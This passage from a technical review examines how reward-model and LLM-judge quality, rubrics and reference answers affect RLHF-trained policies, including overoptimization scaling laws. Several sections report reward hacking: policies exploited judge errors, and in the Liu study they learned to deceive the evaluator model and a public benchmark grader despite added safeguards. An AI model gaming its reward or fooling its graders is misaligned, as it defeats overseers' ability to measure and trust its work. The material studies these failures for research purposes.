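Researchers noticed the weak connection between accuracy and training results before they had a theory to explain it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different fraction of the preference labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as true quality and used the other nine as judges, which gave 90 combinations. Their measure of success is the same as the retained share, with the "true" reward model as the stronger judge.

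More accurate judges tended to train better policies, but the rank correlation was only 0.61 with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. It was 0.75 with best-of-N selection, which involves no training and has the judge pick one of several responses written by the policy. Judges with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained T5 models, which are small and old by current standards, to write long answers to factual questions, and judged relevance, factuality and completeness separately. The reward models that trained the best policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness but less variable rewards for factuality, so reward variance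 would explain only part of the pattern.

This experiment is weak evidence that more accurate judges train worse policies in general. The models that evaluated the policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the best training judges. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, but it is hard to tell whether a policy is better or these evaluators overrate it.

### Good at selecting, poor at training

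Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *RewardBench 2* and tested how well it predicts a judge's performance in both uses. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests, in areas such as factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the judge must score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

The benchmark predicted well how reward models would perform in best-of-N selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven sets of tasks, and each reward model picked among them. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses picked.

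They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The table shows six of them. The last column gives the trained model's average score on nine benchmarks, most of which have checkable answers, so it is weak evidence about open-ended writing. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1.

| Model the judge started from | Judge's preference data | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
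|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The judge with the highest benchmark score improved the policy by 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1. The two judges started from different models. The successful judges were trained from the policy's own model or a close relative, not from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The difference between these starting models is small, because Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ only in later training. The judge's training prompts also mattered. PPO used prompts from the Tulu preference data, and judges that had seen only Skywork data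 did worse than those that had seen Tulu data.

Among judges that matched the policy in both respects, benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all led to final scores of about 60. Accuracy did matter below that range, where a deliberately bad judge that scored 6.1 on the benchmark lowered the policy's score to 38.0. Apparently, once a judge is good enough, further accuracy adds little in a run of this kind. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own policy's model instead of using that reward model directly.

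It is unclear why lineage matters. The Llama-based judges picked the best responses from the 16 candidates, which came from the starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, so poor ranking of that policy's responses doesn't explain their failure. They may have separated the responses too little during training, or made mistakes that mattered only once the policy had changed.

More recently, Melikidze and colleagues labelled preference data in early experiments with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model at the top of RewardBench 2 with a score of 84.1. The models trained on that data got significantly worse, so the team switched to the prompted Qwen3 judge described above, although it scored lower on the benchmark. They give no figures for the comparison. They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs instead of from a judge's scores during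 training. DPO uses only the order of the two responses in a pair, so low reward variance can't be the direct cause. More likely, the reward model systematically put some of these responses in the wrong order.

### Measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses

One could argue that accuracy would be a good guide if researchers measured it on the policy's own responses instead of those in benchmarks.

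In experiments by Razin and colleagues, judges trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking when they were accurate on other models' responses but inaccurate on the policy's own. A judge's accuracy can also depend heavily on which model wrote the responses. The 1.7B probe's agreement with GPT-4o fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when Xie and colleagues tested it on responses from two other model families.

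But measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses doesn't reliably improve the prediction. When Wen and colleagues made this change, the rank correlation between accuracy and PPO results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, within the margin of error, and the correlation for best-of-N selection fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The Llama-based judges of Malik and colleagues were good at choosing among the policy's own responses but still trained it poorly. The judge that shared ArmoRM's rankings was perfectly accurate on every response, but the policy trained slowly with it.

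This happens partly because accuracy weights every pair equally, while training comes to depend on the best responses. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted PPO results better when the test pairs compared a top-ranked response with a middling one. For best-of-N selection, pairs of middling and poor responses were more informative. The PPO result fits the earlier calculation from *Chasing the Tail*, in which errors about the best tenth of responses did far more damage than errors about the worst half.

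The policy's responses also change during training, so a measurement on the starting policy goes out of date. A developer can repeat the measurement every few hundred steps by sampling several responses to each prompt and having a separate evaluator rank them. The developer can also use this sample to check how far apart the judge's scores are, and score it twice with small changes in wording to roughly estimate how much of that spread is noise. These checks take far less compute than a training run for each candidate judge, but they can't guarantee a good choice, since a judge can agree closely with a strong reference and still be open to reward hacking.

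## How much of the supervision comes from rubrics, references and labels

Replacing the judge usually leaves the rest of the supervision as strong as before, because the criteria, reference answers and labels used to train the judge often come from a stronger model or from people.

| Study | What a stronger source supplied | Weakest judge |
|---|---|---|
| *QUBRIC* | Criteria from a 235B model | 32B |
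| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* | Criteria from GPT-5 and correct final answers | 4B |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Criteria from GPT-4o or o3-mini, based on reference answers | 7B |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | Criteria from gpt-oss-120b and a source passage | 20B |
| *Small Language Models as Judges* | Labels from GPT-4o | 0.6B probe |
| Chang and colleagues | Labels from GPT-5 | 8B |
| Raychev and colleagues | Labels from the 32B evaluator | 4B |
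| Liu and colleagues | Scores and reasoning from gpt-oss-120b | Small Qwen3 models |
| Bou and colleagues | Reference answers | Same size as the policy |
| *EvoLM* | Nothing | 0.6B |

In most of these studies, a high retained share would mean that a small model can apply a strong model's instructions. That is useful because judging is the recurring cost, but it doesn't show that weak supervision as a whole is enough.

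### What a reference answer adds

A training question from Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150. GPT-4o turned this into a criterion requiring the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over four hours. As with the criteria in *QUBRIC*, the judge only has to check the response for this dose.

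To measure how much rubrics and reference answers help, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on health conversations with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They varied whether the judge gave a plain rating or used a rubric, and whether a reference answer was available. The judge saw the reference when giving plain ratings, but when a rubric was used, only the model that wrote the rubric saw it. The table gives scores on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations.

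| | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model | 32.0 | 35.9 |

With the same judge, a reference or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and both together added 12. Rubrics written by physicians led to a score of 34.8, which was no better than the score with rubrics that o3-mini wrote from references. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also graded the trained policies, so some of the gains may reflect its preferences, although it graded them against physicians' criteria.

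Having a rubric mattered more than which model wrote it. Without references, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2, and rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.9. The small model's rubrics retained about 78% of the gain that GPT-4o's rubrics gave over the plain rating (8.0 of 10.3 points). But a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of errors, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

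Gunjal and colleagues also changed the judge, using rubrics based on references in one set of runs and plain ratings in the other.

| Training judge | With rubric | Plain rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 | +2.6 |
| Qwen, 32B | 26.2 | 25.4 | +0.8 |
| Qwen, 14B | 25.0 | 24.9 | +0.1 |
| Qwen, 7B | 26.7 | 22.0 | +4.7 |

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the smallest judge lowered the score by 3.3 points without a rubric and by only 1.2 with one. The paper concludes that rubrics make training less dependent on large judges. The evidence for this is thin because it comes mostly from the 7B judge. The rubric hardly helped the 14B judge, and the range of scores across all four judges shrank only from 3.4 to 2.9 points. Each setting has only one score, so the 7B judge's large improvement could partly be luck.

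A test without training supports the same conclusion. The researchers took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved and had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. However, the approved answers were probably also the reference answers used to write the rubrics, which would make them easy to recognize.

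### A judge that can read the source

Bhattarai and colleagues gave their judge even more help by letting it read a source passage hidden from the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The passages came from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents collected by a US government office. Each rubric criterion came with required elements, expected keywords and a scoring guide.

On held-out questions, the policy's score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers from the same documents reached 41.8%. The judge used in training also graded these answers, so we can't tell from these scores whether the answers are better or just score higher with this judge.

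Tests with answer keys give a more independent check, but they don't measure open-ended writing. Accuracy rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on GPQA Main, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 24.2% to 32.3% on its harder Diamond subset. GPQA questions have four options, so the untrained model scored no better than guessing, and some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. Math scores rose less, by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH.

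This was a single training run, with no comparison run that withheld the passage from the judge or used a rubric from a weaker model. It shows that a modest judge can train a policy when given a lot of help, but not which help was necessary.

### Better rubrics for the same judge

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) kept the same training judge (gpt-oss-120b) and rubric writer (GPT-4o), and changed only how GPT-4o produced the rubrics.

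GPT-4o reads eight sample responses and drafts criteria. If more than two samples meet a criterion, it is too broad to separate good responses from better ones, so GPT-4o splits it into two narrower ones. In an invented example, "explains the side effects" might become "names the most dangerous side effect" and "says when to call a doctor". The method discards criteria that repeat others or favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and it stops after 15 rejections. It gives less weight to criteria that responses tend to meet together. In one test, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

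The researchers trained two policies on 4,000 real user prompts and tested them on BiGGen Bench, which covers general assistant tasks, and on the hard subset of HealthBench.

| Policy and test | Untrained | Judge without rubric | Ordinary rubrics | Refined rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general | 77.9 | 78.5 | 79.2 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general | 67.0 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, health | 55.9 | 57.0 | 59.3 | 61.7 |
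| Llama-3.1-8B, health | 37.1 | 44.1 | 47.2 | 49.3 |

Refining the rubrics added 2.1 to 4.2 points over ordinary ones. Ordinary rubrics retained 27%, −2%, 59% and 83% of the gain from refined rubrics, in the order of the table, by the same measure used for weaker judges. A strong judge therefore didn't make up for ordinary rubrics on general tasks. Shen and colleagues also tried the method from *Chasing the Tail*, which did about as well as ordinary rubrics.

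The refined rubrics also contain more information from strong models. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and then used them to judge which of two responses was better. It chose correctly 73.3% of the time when the sample responses it saw while writing the rubrics came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 60.3% when Llama-3.1-8B replaced Gemini. Its accuracy was 55.6% with no rubric and 42.9% with rubrics it wrote without seeing any responses.

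A large model isn't always the best rubric writer. *EvoRubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions and varied which model wrote the rubrics. The policy scored 39.5 on HealthBench when a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B wrote them, 42.3 when GPT-4.1 did, and 45.1 when the policy itself learned to write them. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) compared a trained 8-billion-parameter rubric writer with fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. On four open-ended benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, the policy trained with the small writer scored 3.4 to 13.0 points higher. Rubrics that adapt as the policy changes seem to help more than a larger writer does.

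### Using the rubric without a judge

If most of the supervision comes from the rubric, a policy might learn from it without a judge. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* with two copies of the same model. The student receives only the prompt and writes a response. The teacher, a frozen copy, also receives the rubric and computes next-token probabilities at every point in the student's response. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, so the student learns to answer as if it had been given the rubric.

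This works because models answer much better when they can see the rubric. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B met 33% of the rubric by weight without seeing it and 78% with it. Averaged over four policies, training gave the student only about 20% of this improvement in medicine and 11% in science.

Training without a judge still matched training with one. The researchers compared the method with GRPO using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and GPT-5.4 graded the results. Across the four policies, the average gain in medicine was 6.1 points without a judge and 5.9 with one. In science, the gains were 4.9 and 4.5. GRPO needed about 1.0 million judge calls for the medical run and 1.6 million for the science run.

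For Qwen2.5-7B, they also tried gpt-oss-120b as a stronger judge.

| Training method | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 25.1 | 32.4 |
| Rubric without a judge | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| GRPO, GPT-4o-mini judge | 35.5 | 36.3 |
| GRPO, gpt-oss-120b judge | 36.7 | 39.2 |

GPT-4o-mini retained 90% of the stronger judge's gain in medicine and 57% in science. Training with no judge retained about 100% and 51%. The high share in medicine is therefore very little evidence of the weaker judge's quality, since the policy could do as well without a judge. In science, the stronger judge produced a larger gain than either the weaker judge or the rubric alone could.

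Most of these results come from single runs. The researchers repeated one setting with three seeds, and the best scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so the 3-point difference in science is probably real. They used the evaluator to pick each run's best checkpoint, so these are peak scores.

An answer can satisfy the rubric and still contain false claims. In one check, a language model extracted and verified the factual claims in Qwen2.5-7B's medical answers. By the end of GRPO training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the number of claims per answer had risen from 15.8 to 38.4 and the share that were false from 30.5% to 45.1%, which raised the number of false claims per answer from about 5 to 17. Training without a judge ended with about 9 false claims per answer. A rubric that mostly lists what to include may do little to discourage false additions, whichever judge applies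 it.

### Whether the rubric or the judge matters more

The table compares the effect of improving the rubric with the effect of improving the judge when a rubric is already available.

| Change | Effect on the policy's score |
|---|---|
| **Better rubric, same judge** | |
| Shen and colleagues: ordinary to refined rubrics | +2.1 to +4.2 |
| Gunjal and colleagues: o3-mini sees reference answers | +3.5 |
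| Gunjal and colleagues: 7B Qwen to GPT-4o as writer | +2.3 |
| **Better judge, same rubrics** | |
| Rezaei and colleagues: GPT-4o-mini to gpt-oss-120b | +1.2 and +2.9 |
| Gunjal and colleagues: 7B Qwen to GPT-4o-mini | +1.2 |
| *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*: 3B to 20B | +1.9 and less than +0.5, on average |
| *QUBRIC*: 32B to 235B | −1.5 to +1.0 |

Improving the rubric usually helped more than improving the judge, but the ranges of gains overlap. The studies also use different tests, and there is no common unit for comparing improvements in rubric quality with improvements in judge quality. The result would be different with a judge too weak to apply a rubric at all.

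In the earlier table from Gunjal and colleagues, giving the 7B judge a rubric added 4.7 points, while replacing it with GPT-4o-mini and still using plain ratings added 3.3. For the two middle-sized judges, the rubric added less than a point. The safest reading is that a good rubric can make up for some of the ability a judge lacks, particularly when the judge is small.

### Rubrics written by the policy's own model

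*EvoLM* is the main test of a small judge without help from a stronger model. The policy alternates between 50 training steps of learning to answer and 50 of learning to write the rubrics, while the judge stays fixed.

To train the rubric writer without human labels, the method pairs a current response with one that the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier. It assumes that the newer response is better and rewards rubrics that lead the judge to score it higher:

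rubric reward = 0.7 × (score of newer response − score of older response) + 0.3 × (1 if the rubric has a valid format, otherwise 0)

During training, the model's rubrics began to include the answers more often. The share of criteria with specific expected values rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For example, one prompt was to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before training, the model's rubric included the criterion "correctly calculates the maximum area", so the judge would have to work out the area itself. After training, 80% of the rubric's weight was on giving the correct area, 144.

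This may explain why a small judge was enough. *EvoLM* suggests that a larger judge can interpret vague criteria, which puts less pressure on the writer to be precise. But the paper's scores for different judge sizes, given earlier, show no consistent advantage for small judges.

The claim that weaker judges train better policies is not well supported. According to Stash's *Trend 2 — The bottleneck is the critic, not the generator*, a summary of workshop papers, *Self-Evolving Rubrics* found that policies trained with a 0.6B judge averaged 70.0, against 66.7 with a 14B judge. That paper appears to be earlier work on the same method as *EvoLM*, in which the 14B judge did better, with 69.0 against 67.9. The method changed in between. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, which also seems to be an earlier version, rewarded a rubric only for getting the order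 right, not for the size of the difference. The reversal may have come from that change or from chance.

The method can also produce flawed rubrics, which a small judge can't correct. If the model gets an answer wrong, its rubric can require that wrong answer. And if the policy drifts toward longer or more confident responses, the rubric writer is trained to reward the drift, because the method assumes that newer responses are better.

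### Supervision that is weak in every part

Very few results test weak criteria, weak labels and a weak judge together on open-ended tasks. *EvoLM* comes closest, but only one of its 12 benchmarks, AlpacaEval, tests open-ended responses. Its policy scored 42.2 on AlpacaEval, below the 45.5 reached with fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1. With the same 1.7B judge, fixed rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B did as well as GPT-4.1's, at 45.9. This single result is encouraging for weak supervision, but the size of the gain is unknown because the comparison doesn't include a score for the untrained policy.

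In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, one 7B judge gave plain ratings without a rubric or reference. The policy trained with it was also 7B and scored 22.0, the lowest of the eight runs with different judges.

Gunjal and colleagues tested a weak rubric writer with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a weak judge with rubrics based on references, but not a weak writer with a weak judge. Adding the two losses would probably underestimate the combined loss, because the judge has to fill in whatever the rubric leaves out. In their runs, switching to the 7B judge reduced performance nearly three times as much without a rubric as with one.

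## How long the gains last as training continues

The share of the gains that a weaker judge retains depends on when training stops, as the S-shaped curves above show. Those curves level off, but true quality can also fall once a policy starts to exploit its judge's systematic errors. A policy trained with a weak judge may seem almost as good as one trained with a strong judge after 60 steps, but its true quality may have collapsed by step 1,000.

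### A law for the rise and fall of quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this pattern carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human grading would have cost too much, so they used the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on that model's preferences, and used each one as the judge to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. As the policy trained, true quality rose and then fell, while the judge's score kept rising.

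They plotted true quality against the policy's distance from its starting point, using a measure called KL divergence. It compares the probability of each response the trained policy writes with the probability that response had before training:

KL = average of log(new probability ÷ old probability)

The logarithms are natural ones. If a policy learned to write only the best tenth of the responses it used to write, each of those would become ten times as likely, and the KL would be log 10, or about 2.3. KL behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues work with its square root, d. In their runs KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d is also a rough measure of training time. The curve that fitted their results was:

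true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The formula counts true reward from the starting policy's level, and a and b are constants that depend on the judge. To find the peak, set the slope of the curve to zero. The slope is a − b × log d − b, so the peak lies where:

log d = a ÷ b − 1

At the peak, a − b × log d equals b, so its height is b × d. Quality returns to its starting level when log d = a ÷ b, which is about 2.7 times the peak's distance. Beyond that, the policy is worse than it was before training.

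Gao and colleagues found that as the reward model got larger, *a* hardly changed but *b* fell steadily. They link *a* to random noise in the judge's scores, which wastes some of the training but can't by itself make quality fall. They link *b* mainly to responses unlike those in the judge's training data, which larger judges handle better. A judge's size therefore matters little at first but more as training continues.

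Suppose a is 1 for two judges, and b is 0.30 for the stronger one and 0.35 for the weaker one. (The numbers are invented.)

| Distance d | Strong-judge policy | Weak-judge policy | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.58 | 1.51 | 96% |
| 6.4 (weak judge's peak) | 2.84 | 2.24 | 79% |
| 10.3 (strong judge's peak) | 3.09 | 1.89 | 61% |
| 15.0 | 2.81 | 0.78 | 28% |
| 20.0 | 2.03 | −0.97 | −48% |

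The weak judge retains 72% of the strong judge's gain (2.24 ÷ 3.09) if training stops at each policy's own peak, and 61% if both runs stop when the strong judge's policy peaks. Retaining 72% requires a separate evaluator to find when the weak judge's policy peaks. *QUBRIC*'s high retained shares after 60 steps could come from a stage of training like the one in the first row.

The overall shape of the curve is better established than its exact formula. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the one that fitted and extrapolated best, though they note that it probably fails close to the starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also describes methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, but that a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

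The formula also suggests a remedy. Suppose developers divide the training into k equal stretches and train a new judge on fresh comparisons for each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the true reward becomes:

d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

With the weak judge above and a distance of 10.3, replacing the judge once, at the halfway point, would raise the true reward from 1.89 to 4.39, well above the strong judge's peak of 3.09. Gao and colleagues derived the formula behind this estimate but didn't test it, and they expect it to break down when the stretches between replacements become too short.

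### Judges trained on less data

A judge can also be weak because it learned from few comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved with more. But they found no simple formula for the effect of data.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt. The researchers varied the number of responses and recorded the highest true quality that each model's picks reached. This peak grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

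If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, where M is the number of training comparisons, a judge trained on 3,000 comparisons would reach 80% of the peak of one trained on 300,000. The fitted curves also add a constant, so the real share would differ somewhat. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well in several settings, and it also implies steeply diminishing returns from more data. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

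In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the best KL divergence from the starting policy grows with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the best KL by about 2.3 units. This figure doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, because Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing responses. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL than selection does, both to improve a policy and to overoptimize it.

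All these experiments used judges that output a score without reasoning. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and that the law might not hold for models that could.

### Judges that reason before they score

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, trained policies on open-ended requests for up to 1,200 steps, far longer than in most of the comparisons above. They trained Qwen3 judges to predict the 0-to-9 scores given by gpt-oss-120b, which also evaluated the policies.

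The judges that scored directly had 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and learned only to predict the evaluator's scores. The reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate the evaluator's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

judge's reward = 1 − (error in the score)² ÷ 81

The largest possible error is 9, so valid answers get a reward between 0 and 1, and invalid answers get −1. An error of 3 points still gets 0.89. This second stage mainly taught the judges to follow the required format. The share of malformed outputs fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

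The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The main runs did not penalize policies for drifting from the starting model. Both the training judge and the evaluator scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts as training went on.

With judges that scored directly, the results followed the pattern Gao and colleagues found. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while the evaluator's scores rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even with the 14-billion-parameter judge, every policy ended with low scores from the evaluator. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the fall.

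With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the evaluator's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly, and were still high at the end. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, eventually got worse, but they reached a higher peak and fell less severely than those trained with the direct judge of the same size.

Liu and colleagues then varied how the judges worked. The table shows each judge's agreement with the evaluator, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

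| Training judge | Agreement with the evaluator | Policies according to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, direct score, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, never saw the evaluator's reasoning | 85.1 | Reward hacking, as with direct judges |
| 8B, reasoning, never saw the evaluator's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking, as with direct judges |
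| 8B, short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse on average than with long |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the evaluator is a poor guide to whether policies trained with it will keep improving. The judge with the highest agreement scored directly, using rubrics written by the evaluator, and its policies still collapsed. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than a point, but only the one that had learned from the evaluator's reasoning produced policies that kept improving.

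The failure with rubrics limits what the earlier rubric results show. The rubrics in this experiment contained useful information, since they raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. But they raised the trained judge's agreement by only about 2 points and did not protect the policies trained with it in a long run. However, the judge used the rubric as guidance for one overall score, and scoring each criterion separately might have worked differently.

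Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama policy with 8-billion-parameter judges that compare two responses at a time. The judge that reasoned agreed with the evaluator on 94.8% of pairs, and the judge that didn't reason agreed on 90.0%. Again, only the policy trained with the reasoning judge kept its high score. Training took about six times as long as with single scores, so they did not run larger experiments of this kind.

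### When the evaluator is fooled too

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies trained with reasoning judges had learned to fool the evaluator. In more than 100 outputs they checked from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, the high scores came from deceiving the evaluator, not from good answers. The scores therefore don't show that a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons is far better than a 14-billion-parameter one that doesn't.

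The researchers had seen similar outputs in preliminary runs, so the evaluator's instructions already included safeguards against them. The researchers changed the instructions several more times to target this policy's behaviour, but the evaluator still failed to detect it.

The same kind of deceptive output also scored well on a public benchmark. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and OpenAI's o4-mini at 79.8%. GPT-4.1 was not used to train the judge, and the benchmark uses different prompts and compares responses in pairs. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%. But the Llama policy trained with the pairwise judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It also relied on deceiving the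 grader. The two Qwen policies trained with single-score judges did not do as well on the benchmark.

The evaluator's reasoning may matter because a judge that learned to reason like the evaluator probably makes the same errors, so outputs that exploit the judge's errors are likely to get high scores from the evaluator too. A judge that learned only the evaluator's scores has more errors of its own, and the evaluator can detect when a policy exploits them. If so, the policies in both groups were hacking their rewards, and the evaluator detected it only when the judge's errors differed from its own. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

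This matters for every retained share calculated from a model's scores, including most of those above. The calculation assumes the evaluator's scores track true quality equally well for both policies. If the weak judge's policy has learned to fool the evaluator and the strong judge's policy hasn't, the share can exceed 100% even though the weak judge's policy is useless. A stronger evaluator doesn't remove the problem, since the evaluator in this study, gpt-oss-120b, was already much larger than any policy or judge.

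An evaluator from another model family, as recommended earlier, should still help, but this study doesn't show how much, because GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses. It's safer to have people read a sample of outputs from late in training as well. In this case, such a check should have been prompted when the evaluator's score rose suddenly after hundreds of steps of slow progress, and when an 8-billion-parameter model appeared to write better than much larger ones.

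This problem affects short training runs less, because the policies needed hundreds of steps to find outputs that worked. But short runs can also fail to show most of the difference between two judges.

### The same decline with rubrics

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the decline while using rubrics to train Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini was the judge and marked every criterion. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on questions outside the training set. Claude costs about 20 times as much to run, so it would have been impractical for scoring every training response.

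On medical questions, Claude and GPT-4o-mini both gave the 8-billion-parameter policy higher scores until about step 240, when Claude's score peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then declined while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. Claude's score fell more steeply on science questions, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

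The size of the gap alone proves little, since Claude may simply be a stricter grader. But Claude's scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose, which a constant difference in strictness can't explain. The pattern could still mislead if Claude's errors changed as the policy changed. The responses were also evidence of reward hacking. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every response to a science question hit the length limit. A growing gap between two graders is a sign of reward hacking, but the result from Liu and colleagues is a reason for caution even when both scores rise together, because the policy may be fooling both graders.

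By step 600, GPT-4o-mini credited 87.7% of the medical criteria and Claude 48.7%. In nearly all disagreements, GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that Claude rejected. This leniency did harm because it raised the scores of some kinds of response more than others, and the policy learned to write those kinds.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues address this by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A standard opening that satisfies a criterion such as "well organized" earns nothing when that criterion is left out, but a response that is better in many ways still scores well.

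Suppose one response beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If every criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first lead and 1 for the second. Leaving out criteria at random therefore makes the reward for exploiting a single criterion less reliable. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

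The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The gap is GPT-4o-mini's score minus Claude's, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Questions | Share of criteria left out | Peak score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
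| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Leaving out criteria hardly changed the peak but reduced the later decline. On science questions, it raised the late average by 6 to 7 points. The benefit was largest on criteria that required substance. For example, leaving out half of each rubric raised the share of criteria about comparing findings or methods that Claude credited at step 600 from 41.9% to 55.9%.

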